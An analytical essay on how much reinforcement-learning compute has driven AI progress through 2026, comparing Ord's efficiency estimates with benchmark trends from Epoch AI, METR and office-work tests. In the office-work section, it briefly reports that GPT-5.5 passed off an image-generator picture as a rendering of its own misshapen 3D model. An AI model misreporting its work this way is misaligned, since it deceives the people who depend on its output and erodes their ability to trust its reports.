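These differences are large over a year. A horizon that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold, one that doubles every 129 days grows 7-fold, and one that doubles every seven months, METR's original estimate, grows a little over 3-fold. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, against threefold before 2024. Its summary forecasts that growth will likely return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of compute spending. The post also predicts that RL scaling will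 last "probably not much more than another year".

METR's measurements reached the limit of their reliable range before the forecast came due. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. In May METR gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that anything above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks. METR's series therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed after the spring of 2026, when the ECI for OpenAI's models started climbing faster.

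### Grok 4 and GPT-5

Two releases in the summer of 2025 came closest to a public test of RL scaling.

xAI had run RL for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining, and if the gains on OpenAI's o3 chart carried over, the result should have been well clear of the field. Its ECI was 146.9, level with the 147.1 of o3, a model three months older. Compared with its own predecessor it did much better. Grok 3 scored 139.1, so xAI gained 7.8 points in the five months or so between the two launches, about 19 points a year. So the extra compute may have worked as advertised for a company that was catching up. It did not buy a lead.

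Expectations were higher for GPT-5. *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April, had described a rapid run-up to superhuman AI, and GPT-5 was the first major release that readers could compare with that scenario. GPT-5 scored 150, 2.9 points above o3. Had the 2024 pace of 23 points a year continued from o1, it would have reached about 157. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, 14 points a year, gives about 152, and the 6 points a year of models without reasoning gives a little over 146. GPT-5 therefore fell slightly below the reasoning trend. This comparison slightly favors GPT-5, since Epoch AI fitted that trend to data that include it.

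In a LessWrong thread started by the user tdko, one of the scenario's authors agreed that progress seemed slower than in *AI 2027* and accepted that people could fairly judge the team on its published curve, a simplified version of the original model. The author also argued that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the original model's central path, which reached its milestone in March 2027. Progress looks more favorable on time horizons than on the ECI. Horizons rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 in 164 days, doubling every 89 days, the same rate as METR's trend.

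Perceptions of progress were worse than the results on either measure. Transformer wrote that December that much of the year's debate had been about whether progress was slowing, which it attributed to the gains being most visible in coding agents, which most people never use. It cited a report in The Information that better models hardly mattered to the average ChatGPT user any more, since the existing ones already handled the average question.

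### What changed in 2026

OpenAI's faster progress began in April 2026 with GPT-5.5, which was its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. Anthropic also sped up, and an outside body has looked at its internal numbers.

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It used Anthropic's own version of the ECI and included unreleased models. Globaia reports that scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since then, 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the speedup.

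Anthropic built the index itself, which is a concern, but Epoch AI's public table allows a rough check. There, the score of Anthropic's best model rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), or 13 points a year. By June 2026 it had reached 162.5 (Fable 5), or 22 points a year, 1.7 times the earlier pace. Measuring instead to Claude Opus 5 in July, which scored slightly lower, gives 18 points a year. The speed-up therefore also appears on Epoch's index, though it looks smaller than on Anthropic's.

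It is harder to say whether this acceleration is a trend or a single step. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successor), accepts that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a one-time step and the pace otherwise staying the same, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Benjamin Todd had earlier found that Mythos represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's index, while another chart seemed to place it on trend. A reader replied that both charts use the same Anthropic data.

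When METR added other companies' models to the fit, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. That figure is more accurate if Anthropic was merely trailing in 2025 and then caught up, but too low if the rivals' earlier models were more tuned to the benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would show others how to go faster.

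### Mathematics and code

Epoch AI warned in April that the three measures on which it found an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and laboratories have focused their RL. Its fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted these results best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggested that RL training had not targeted this kind of work, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

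Gains in the favoured fields are very large. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which contains the benchmark's hardest problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports 97.6% for Astra. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores aren't for identical problems, but no plausible correction accounts for a gap that large.

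Gains in coding are harder to judge. According to Globaia, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, rose from 31% to 83%. OpenAI stopped using that benchmark in February 2026, after an audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. On the newer SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.5 solved 58.6%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long command-line jobs, Astra scored about 57.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%, according to MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools.

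Models that are strong in one field aren't always strong in others. A commenter in tdko's thread observed that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead of o3 on olympiad mathematics but behind it on coding and on METR's tasks, while Claude models were weak at mathematics but near the top as coding agents.

### Office work

OpenAI's GDPval, in which experts judge a model's work against a professional's, was the optimists' best chance to show that gains were broad. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported at the benchmark's launch that September that its tasks, which include legal briefs, engineering drawings and nursing care plans, come from nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of American output. GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71% of the time in December 2025, according to Kourabi and Patel. GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% four months later.

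That is fast progress on work that no program can grade. But Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that GDPval covers mostly digital jobs. Each task also comes as a tidy prompt with the documents attached. Kourabi and Patel add that the tasks skew towards unusually specific digital work. They also describe laboratories hiring experts to write training tasks, and these are the same sort of experts who would help build a test like GDPval. Part of the rise may therefore come from training on similar tasks.

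Scores drop sharply on other tests of office work that give the model a longer or messier job. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, had AI agents do complete freelance projects, such as web apps and architectural models, that professionals had done for pay, and human judges decided whether the results were at least as good. Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%, Opus 4.8 reached 8.3%, and Fable 5 reached 16.1%. GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, although it won or tied 84.9% of the time on GDPval. The Center for AI Safety's original post shows that on one project GPT-5.5 passed off a picture from an image generator as a rendering of its own 3D model, which was untextured and misshapen.

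The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested agents in working business software for personnel, IT and customer service by grading the final state of the databases. Its other test, AA-Briefcase, gives a model projects that would take weeks and are spread over thousands of chat threads, emails and data files. Fable 5, which led the first test, also led this one but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* presents a similar test for bookkeeping.

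| Test | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | GPT-5.5 | Won or tied on 84.9% | The Next Web |
| Business software | Fable 5 | 51% of tasks | Artificial Analysis |
| Accounting | Fable 5 | 56.4% of criteria | Mercor |
| Freelance projects | Fable 5 | 16.1% as good as the professional's | Human Progress |
| AA-Briefcase | Fable 5 | 3% of tasks fully solved | The Decoder |

Mercor ran every accounting task eight times, which makes its results the most useful for judging reliability. The best model solved 21.5% of tasks at least once in eight tries, but no model solved more than 2.6% on all eight. For 58% of the tasks, no model produced a full solution on any try. Mercor supplies human experts to AI laboratories, so it has some interest in finding gaps for them to fill, but its figures fall well within the range of the others.

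Progress can be fast even when scores on a hard test are low. The freelance figure nearly quadrupled between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, released four months apart, though the testers had also given the newer models better software to work with. None of the office tests goes back far enough to show whether models improved faster at this kind of work after o1 than before.

In its newest test, reported on 17 November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. The six included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

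### Computer use and unfamiliar games

Epoch AI correctly predicted that reliable computer use would lag well behind reasoning. GPT-5.5 reached 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks on an ordinary desktop. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. This is a large improvement, and the time saved may matter as much to customers as the seven-point gain. But Astra still left more than a quarter of the tasks undone, in a year when models could solve nearly all contest mathematics problems.

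Results on unfamiliar games are the strongest evidence that RL helps with more than what laboratories train for. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts the player in small interactive worlds without instructions. People can solve all of them. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%, and in July Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. In September Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of earlier steps. Only the lower score is comparable with those of older models. OpenAI's launch chart used the higher one, and MindStudio objected that the older models on that chart had run under less favourable conditions. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the foundation as saying that Astra beat the foundation's human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels.

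The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, on a test designed to resist preparation, was steeper than any in the mathematics record. But models did not learn as readily in another game. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench that July, a complex board game that tests whether a model improves by playing, and models struggled to learn from their own attempts. This result could already be out of date, since Astra came out two months later and a model that handles ARC-AGI-3 well might do better.

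### OpenAI's own research tasks

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (2026) judged that OpenAI's models' scores on tasks from the company's real research work were flat in early 2026. That period overlaps with the slow growth in OpenAI's ECI scores between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, so the flat scores may be a poor guide to the models that followed. In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

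Practitioners were more enthusiastic. Latent Space, which had early access to Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens on practical jobs, called it one of a new class of models that can do an AI engineer's work. But this assessment came on launch day from people who build software, the field where most observers agree the gains are largest.

### Pace and breadth against the forecasts

Progress has been faster than in the pretraining era, as predicted. The frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen at roughly twice its earlier rate for more than two years, and METR's time-horizon estimates are consistent with this, though they are limited evidence. Extrapolating from the jump between GPT-4o and o1 would have overestimated the pace of progress over the following 15 months by a factor of two. The faster trend also began before o1, so the pace alone is weaker evidence of gains from RL than it appears.

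Forecasts of broad gains have been partly right. By the autumn of 2026 the gains had reached desktop software, unfamiliar games and individual office tasks, a wider range than Epoch AI expected when it predicted that the near-term leap would stay narrow. Models still cannot do most whole projects with scattered information, and they are unreliable even at tasks they sometimes complete. Amodei expected varied training to make models generalize. The record so far is consistent with that, but equally consistent with laboratories buying training tasks for one kind of work after another.

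Forecasters who expected progress to slow after RL caught up with the rest of training hedged with "may" or "possibly", so they can't be badly wrong. The best single test is xAI, the first company to reach that point. Its models improved by about 19 points a year between Grok 3 and Grok 4, but by only 7.0 points between Grok 4 and Grok 4.5, released almost exactly a year later. That was half the pace of the frontier. The slowdown argument predicts this result, but xAI is only one company, and much else was happening there that could have affected its progress.

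The frontier stayed on its straight-line trend through the summer of 2026, and progress at both OpenAI and Anthropic sped up. Perhaps growth in RL compute had not yet slowed at those two companies, or other inputs compensated. The LessWrong post allowed until 2027 for progress to return to a slower pace, and METR will need longer tasks to detect the change if it comes.

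## What a tenfold increase in RL compute buys

xAI's slower year after Grok 4 fits the idea that RL becomes expensive once it matches pretraining, but one company's record can't show how expensive. That depends on how much each tenfold increase in RL compute adds to a model's scores. In October 2025 Ord put a number on it, working mainly from two charts that OpenAI had published. His forecast that cheap RL scaling would soon end rests on that number.

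### Two slopes on the o1 chart

Ord estimated that the training-compute and inference-compute panels of OpenAI's o1 chart each cover a hundredfold increase. The November version of his essay includes a copy of the chart with relative values on the compute axes, which confirms his estimate. He read off the scores at each end, then did the same for the chart from o3's launch, which uses a different version of the AIME.

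| Chart | What increased | Increase | AIME score | Points per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, right panel | Inference compute | 100× | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, left panel | RL compute | 100× | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o3 | RL compute | 10,000× | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

RL's slope is a little over half the inference slope, and Ord rounded it to half. On that basis, RL needs twice as many tenfold steps for the same gain. A hundredfold increase in inference is two steps, so RL needs four, or 10,000 times the compute. The unrounded slopes give smaller figures for the same 60-point rise:

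60 ÷ 16.5 = 3.6 tenfold steps, or about 4,300 times the compute

60 ÷ 15.5 = 3.9 tenfold steps, or about 7,400 times the compute

So 10,000 is a round figure on the high side. Errors in reading the charts could matter more. If Ord misread each end of o1's training panel by three points, the true rise could be anywhere from 27 to 39 points, and the multiplier from 1,200 to 28,000. The same error on the o3 chart gives a narrower range, 3,400 to 19,000, because that chart spans four tenfold steps instead of two.

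The evidence for the inference slope is broader than for the RL slope, which comes from one company and one mathematics contest. Ord found about the same inference slope for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of the AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles. He also noted that some models level off below 80% or climb more slowly.

Ord also checked these slopes against the models' token use. If RL's slope is half the inference slope, a tenfold increase in RL compute should help about as much as tripling the tokens used at inference, since three is roughly half of tenfold on a log scale. That matches the threefold gap in tokens between o1 and o3, although the two models differed in other ways. The similar gap between o3 and GPT-5 isn't independent evidence, because Ord used it to infer GPT-5's RL compute.

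### A million times the compute for one GPT-sized step

Ord then estimated how much RL compute would match a full generation of pretraining. Each GPT model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. He used two earlier estimates, one from work on board games, that 100 times the training compute improves a model as much as about 1,000 times the inference compute. On his figures, RL needs 100 times the compute to match each tenfold increase in inference, so it would need a million times the compute to match a generation of pretraining.

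With the unrounded slopes, Ord's estimate of the RL compute needed for a GPT-sized gain falls from a million times to between 280,000 and 640,000 times. The conversion from pretraining to inference matters much more. If 100 times the inference compute were enough to match 100 times the training compute, RL would need only four tenfold steps, or 10,000 times the compute. A reader of the essay, reasoning differently, guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold steps as pretraining, where Ord's figures imply three times as many. That would put a GPT-sized gain at 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute.

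To show why a millionfold increase in RL compute was out of reach, Ord imagined replacing every GPU in xAI's 200,000-GPU data centre with five data centres of the same size, then training on five years of the world's electricity. The smaller estimates are more plausible but would still take years to reach. If RL compute grows fourfold a year after it matches pretraining, a 1,000-fold increase takes five years, a 10,000-fold increase over six and a half, and a millionfold increase ten. At the same rate, a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute takes a little over three years.

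### The bill for one more step

Poor returns from scaling RL did little harm while RL was a small share of training costs. In Ord's example, the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, an increase of only about 9%. Once a laboratory spends as much on RL as on pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining. Each further tenfold increase multiplies the total by nearly ten.

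Ten times the RL compute can also reduce inference costs. If it lets a model reach the same score with a third of the tokens, the inference bill for that level of ability falls by two-thirds. The table applies this to a model whose pretraining cost $100 million. The last column gives the inference bill, before the saving, at which the saving equals the cost of the extra RL.

| RL spending before the step | Total training bill grows | Extra cost | Inference bill that repays it |
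|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.09× | $9 million | $13.5 million |
| $10 million | 1.8× | $90 million | $135 million |
| $100 million | 5.5× | $900 million | $1.35 billion |
| $1 billion | 9.2× | $9 billion | $13.5 billion |

Ord wrote that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them. To justify the next step at parity, though, a company would need to spend nearly seven times the training bill on inference for that one model, and it might replace the model within months. This supports Ord's claim that cheap scaling ends around parity, but a company with enough customers could still find the next step worthwhile.

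When a laboratory spends equally on pretraining and RL, scaling up either one tenfold costs the same. By Ord's exchange rates, ten times the pretraining is worth as much as using about 30 times as many tokens at inference, while ten times the RL is worth about three times as many. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining therefore yields about three times the gain for the same money. If the gains from the two simply add up, a laboratory gets the most from its budget by spending about three dollars on pretraining for every dollar on RL, and xAI's equal split put too much into RL.

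There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. Ord's rate for pretraining comes from the years when scaling pretraining worked well, and he believed that this scaling had since stalled. RL can also teach skills that ordinary text doesn't contain, such as operating a particular program, so a lab might rationally spend most of its compute on RL even if each step adds little to a mathematics score.

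### One bit per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord proposed a theory of why RL should scale badly. The essay compares how many bits of information a model can learn from each token in pretraining and in RL. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

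In pretraining, the model sees the correct next token after every guess. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model can learn from each token. A model that already knows which tokens are common can learn about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, the context makes most tokens fairly predictable, and Ord estimated that the model learns about 3 bits from each. As a rough check, he divided GPT-4's storage capacity, about 3 × 10^13 bits, by its roughly 10^13 training tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

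In RL, the model writes a long attempt and learns only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit of information. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 in the May 2025 version. At more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, under a thirty-thousandth of the pretraining figure. Ord guessed that a model writes about a million tokens per attempt on the long software tasks in METR's tests, which would mean pretraining provides about three million times as much information per token.

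A pass-or-fail attempt yields at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. A 5% success rate yields about 0.29 bits per attempt, and a 99% success rate about 0.08. Training a good model to be very reliable therefore yields little information per attempt, though many paying customers need that reliability.

Ord himself listed several weaknesses in the argument. It sets an upper limit on learning, and a model may fall well short of that limit in pretraining too. Partial credit could provide more than one bit per attempt. Some information is also more useful than other information, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is of very little use.

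He expected the main drawback to be narrowness, with models doing well in the areas laboratories trained them for but surprising their makers with new abilities less often than GPT-3 and GPT-4 had. Models' weak results on whole office projects somewhat support this prediction, though rising scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, count somewhat against it.

### Why low efficiency alone doesn't flatten the line

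A reader pointed out a gap between this theory and the charts. Suppose RL needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to teach the same amount, at every stage of training. On a log-linear scale, this gives

score = a + b × log10(compute ÷ 10,000) = (a − 4b) + b × log10(compute)

The line moves down by 4b, but its slope is still b. If b is 15 points, RL starts 60 points behind pretraining and then improves at the same rate. A constant handicap can't explain a flatter line, because for that RL's efficiency would have to fall during training, and faster than pretraining's.

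The reader suggested three ways that could happen. Each result becomes less informative as a model's success rate approaches 100%, though something similar happens in pretraining. A model can also overfit to a limited set of problems. And each token carries less information as attempts get longer, which he thought clearly counted against RL.

Ord accepted that his theory had the wrong shape to explain the slope, and followed up the point about length. DeepSeek's chart for R1-Zero shows attempts growing steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps:

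1. After 10 times as many steps, the model has used 100 times as much compute.
2. If the score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in steps, it therefore rises by b points for every hundredfold increase in compute.
3. Per tenfold increase in compute, the gain is b ÷ 2.

That would halve the slope, but the square law holds only roughly because R1-Zero's attempts didn't start from zero length. With the lengths above, going from step 800 to step 8,000 multiplies total tokens by about 51 instead of 100, so the slope over that stretch falls by a factor of about 1.7.

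Ord's estimates imply that RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, and longer attempts would account for at most a factor of two. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from his assumption that inference scales less well than pretraining. He noted that without this assumption, longer attempts could explain the whole gap, but he wasn't sure the argument was right.

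If this explanation holds, RL's poor slope depends partly on how laboratories run it. They could limit the length of attempts, or reduce overfitting by spending more on problems once compute becomes the larger expense. The reader expected this extra spending to move the slope back towards that of pretraining. But laboratories also want models to handle longer tasks, which require longer attempts.

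### Where extra inference stops helping

Another reader objected to the exchange rate between training and inference. More tokens raise a model's score only up to a limit, and in his view training raises that limit. He argued that more inference can't make up for less training, since GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 when both have huge inference budgets. He asked whether xAI could match Grok 4 by running the pre-RL version 100 times longer.

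Suppose a model gains 30 points for each tenfold increase in tokens and levels off at 50% once it uses 10,000 tokens. With more RL, it keeps improving up to 100,000 tokens and reaches 80%. The two versions might score almost the same at 5,000 tokens, but no number of extra tokens would get the first version past 50%. The rule that ten times the RL compute gives the same gain as three times the inference compute holds only while both versions are still improving with more tokens.

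Ord's essay supports part of this. In it, he noted that some models level off below 80%, and that RL let Claude 3.7 Sonnet make good use of answers about 30 times as long. In his reply, he said most of RL's benefit came from making longer answers useful. He was concerned that someone has to pay for those longer answers every time they use the model.

Ord and the reader then disagreed about who would pay. Ord estimated that many consumers spend about $1 a day on AI, and that a GPT-sized gain from inference alone would need 1,000 times the compute per question, or $1,000 a day. He doubted that most people would soon spend more than $10 a day. The reader replied that customers will pay more for models that can do longer tasks, because those models are worth more to them. Ord thought this plausible for industrial uses such as coding but remained sceptical. They could both be right if businesses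 pay for long attempts at valuable work while ordinary users see little change.

The reader also forecast that the next three tenfold increases in RL compute would bring at least as much benefit as the previous three. He agreed that they would take longer, because laboratories would have to increase their total compute to make them. The forecast is conditional and has no date, and scoring it would require a measure of "benefit".

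### Epoch AI's reply

In a longer response in February 2026, Epoch AI agreed with Ord that scaling inference often seems more efficient than scaling RL for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference. It thought the returns to inference might even be better than he had estimated, because he had mostly left out methods such as running many attempts and keeping the best. It also agreed that RL helps largely by making long answers useful. But like Ord's critic, it thought RL lets models do some tasks they could not otherwise solve with any inference budget, including many of METR's.

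Its first objection was that inference costs may not remain a burden, since the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls fast. It also advised taking the 10,000× figure "with a grain of salt", because Ord had read slopes off a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and outsiders can't see the details that often change such slopes. The labelled copy in Ord's November version partly answers this by confirming the range of the compute axis, but it adds no data points and no evidence from a second company or benchmark.

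Epoch AI also argued that the slope has probably improved, citing two curves from the study by Khatri and colleagues. A recipe called ScaleRL rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the RL method DeepSeek used for R1. If OpenAI similarly doubled its slope, a tenfold increase in RL compute would add 33 points instead of 16.5, and going from 20% to 80% would take about 66 times the RL compute. That is less than the hundredfold increase in inference that Ord used as his comparison, so better algorithms could remove the disadvantage.

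The study doesn't show that this happened. Its runs used much less compute than o1 or o3, as Epoch AI acknowledged, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1's method performed more like GRPO or ScaleRL. Epoch AI's argument about incentives is more persuasive. RL was a small part of the cost of making o1 and o3, so OpenAI had little reason to use it efficiently then, and much more reason once RL became expensive.

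The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 can't settle the matter either. Ord took the threefold saving in tokens as a sign that RL compute had grown tenfold at the old slope, but twice the slope and about three times the RL compute would produce the same saving.

Epoch AI also thought that much of the effort since o3 had gone into new kinds of task rather than into pushing mathematics and coding as far as possible. If so, the slope on a mathematics contest understates what laboratories got for their money. A commenter using the name Peter wrote, under a copy of Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a model's expensive long answers can become training data for the next model once a developer has filtered out the bad ones, so some spending on inference also improves later models. Peter also noted that public comparisons can't isolate the effect of RL because they mix changes in the base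 model, the later training and the test settings.

Another commenter there, MattJ, suspected that laboratories had made RL more efficient without telling anyone. He said the sceptics would be right if RL-trained systems showed no substantial gains within 18 to 24 months despite continued investment. He wrote on 31 October 2025, so the deadline falls between April and October 2027. The gains of 2026 support his view, but a new base model could have produced many of them. Yarrow Bouchard, one of the sceptics, asked why anyone should expect a breakthrough now more than at any other time in the past ten years.

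### Curves with a ceiling

Laboratories can avoid some of these problems by running controlled experiments, in which they change one thing at a time. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on theirs, nearly three times what DeepSeek reported for all of R1's training after the base model. They wanted a way to judge whether a new method would still help at larger scale. Instead of a straight line, they fitted an S-shaped curve, and curves of this type usually take a form like

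score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^steepness)

Apart from the starting score, three numbers set the curve's shape. The *ceiling* is the score that training approaches but never passes. The *midpoint* is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. The *steepness* is how quickly the score rises from its start towards the ceiling as compute increases. The table gives two invented examples, both with a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint of 100 units of compute.

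| RL compute (units) | Score, steepness 0.5 | Gain from last step | Score, steepness 1 | Gain from last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | – | 20.6% | – |
| 10 | 34.4% | 9.0 | 25.5% | 4.9 |
| 100 | 50.0% | 15.6 | 50.0% | 24.5 |
| 1,000 | 65.6% | 15.6 | 74.5% | 24.5 |
| 10,000 | 74.5% | 9.0 | 79.4% | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 78.2% | 3.6 | 79.9% | 0.5 |

Between 10 and 1,000 units, the gentler curve gains 15.6 points per tenfold step, almost the same as Ord read off OpenAI's charts. The next two steps would add 9 and then 3.6 points, although a straight line fitted to that hundredfold range alone would predict 15.6 for each. Ord knew this and assumed that the straight line was the middle of a larger S-curve. The o3 chart is better evidence than the o1 chart because it covers four tenfold steps and ends at 88%, so any ceiling for that model on that test must be at least 88%. The chart doesn't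 show where the ceiling is on harder tests.

The three numbers also distinguish two kinds of improvement that a single slope combines. Moving the midpoint lower lets a method reach the same final score with less compute, while raising the ceiling lets it reach a score that the old method never could. A laboratory choosing between two recipes after a short run could easily pick the one that rises faster and then find that it levels off at a lower score.

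If each type of problem has its own S-curve, as Peter suggested in another comment, a model's overall progress could look smoother than its progress on any one type. When gains in contest mathematics flatten, the lab moves its compute to coding or office work, where gains are still steep. Overall progress would stay steady as long as the lab kept finding new kinds of tasks to train on, so the supply of tasks could limit progress more than the shape of any one curve.

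### Steps are not compute

The best recent curves from laboratories plot scores against training steps, and a step isn't a fixed amount of compute. Microsoft AI raised its limit on attempt length 16-fold during MAI-Thinking-1's main run. If attempts grew in proportion to the limit, a step at the end used 16 times as much compute as a step at the start.

In a hypothetical run with five stages of an equal number of steps, where the limit on attempt length doubles at each new stage and attempts always fill it, the stages use 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of compute. The last stage adds 25% to the number of steps but more than doubles the compute, from 15 units to 31. On a logarithmic axis, it covers 0.10 of a tenfold increase in steps and 0.32 of a tenfold increase in compute. If Microsoft AI had plotted its results against compute, a line that looks straight against steps would be about three times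 flatter over that stage.

The true effect is probably smaller, since attempts don't always run to the limit, and the company's change of base model partway through could have pushed the scores up. Some flattening seems normal, since R1-Zero's attempts grew longer even before DeepSeek raised the limit. Meta's equally smooth curve for Muse Spark needs the same check before anyone uses it to support log-linear scaling in compute. Smooth progress per step still helps the laboratory running the training see early that a run has gone wrong, but a forecaster needs to know how much compute each point takes.

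### Tenfold steps in released models

Comparing released models gives a rougher measure, because the models also differ in other ways. In three cases there is at least some evidence that a company raised RL compute tenfold from one model to the next. The gains are in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| From | To | Evidence for the tenfold step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | o3 | OpenAI's launch chart | 4.4 |
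| o3 | GPT-5 | Ord's inference from token use | 2.9 |
| Grok 3 | Grok 4 | xAI's statement | 7.8 |

Each score is uncertain by a point or two, which is a large error when the gain is only three or four points. The Grok figure is the largest partly because xAI was catching up with other companies' models. The gains also include the effects of other changes between releases, so RL compute alone probably contributed less.

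Even so, these gains are too small to explain the recent pace of progress if RL compute now grows only as fast as total training compute. That growth, fourfold a year, is about 0.6 of a tenfold step and would add between 1.7 and 4.7 points a year at these rates. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year. RL compute would have to grow between 60-fold and 70,000-fold a year to account for all of that. Either laboratories now get much more from each tenfold step than they did in 2025, or most of the progress comes from something else.

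## How much of the gain came from longer reasoning, new base models and better recipes

Between 2024 and 2026, RL compute changed, but models also wrote longer answers, some companies replaced their base models, and training methods improved. A rise in scores supports the forecasts about RL compute only to the extent that RL compute caused it.

### Equal length, then thirty times longer

Longer answers are the hardest cause to separate from RL, because RL training teaches a model to use them. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the two using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model and treating the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6, as its base model.

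He worked from Epoch AI's test results:

1. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis. The points lay close to a straight line.
2. From the line he read the score the model would get if its answers were as short as the older model's. Its lead at that length is the gain from RL at equal cost per answer.
3. He credited the rest of the rise to longer answers.

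| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer answers (points) | Longer answers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest answers on MATH, a set of school competition problems, were about 30 times as long as the older model's, and the user pays for that extra length every time. The split of the gain on AIME is the least reliable of the three because a straight line can't fit scores near 0% or 100%. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and the gain at equal length was still much the smaller part of the total.

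Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Sonnet 3.6 was the base model. If Anthropic also improved the base, some of the six points on MATH came from that improvement, so RL's gain at equal length was even smaller and Ord's conclusion is stronger.

The split separates the company's one-time costs from the costs users pay with every answer, not the causes of the gain. Sonnet 3.6 had no training in using answers 30 times as long, so RL may have been necessary for all 34 points. Measuring the effect of length alone would require making the older model write answers that long and scoring them. The nearest experiment tested Karan and Du's sampling method, which came close to the scores of a short RL run, but only with small models writing short answers.

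### Worth ten times the pretraining

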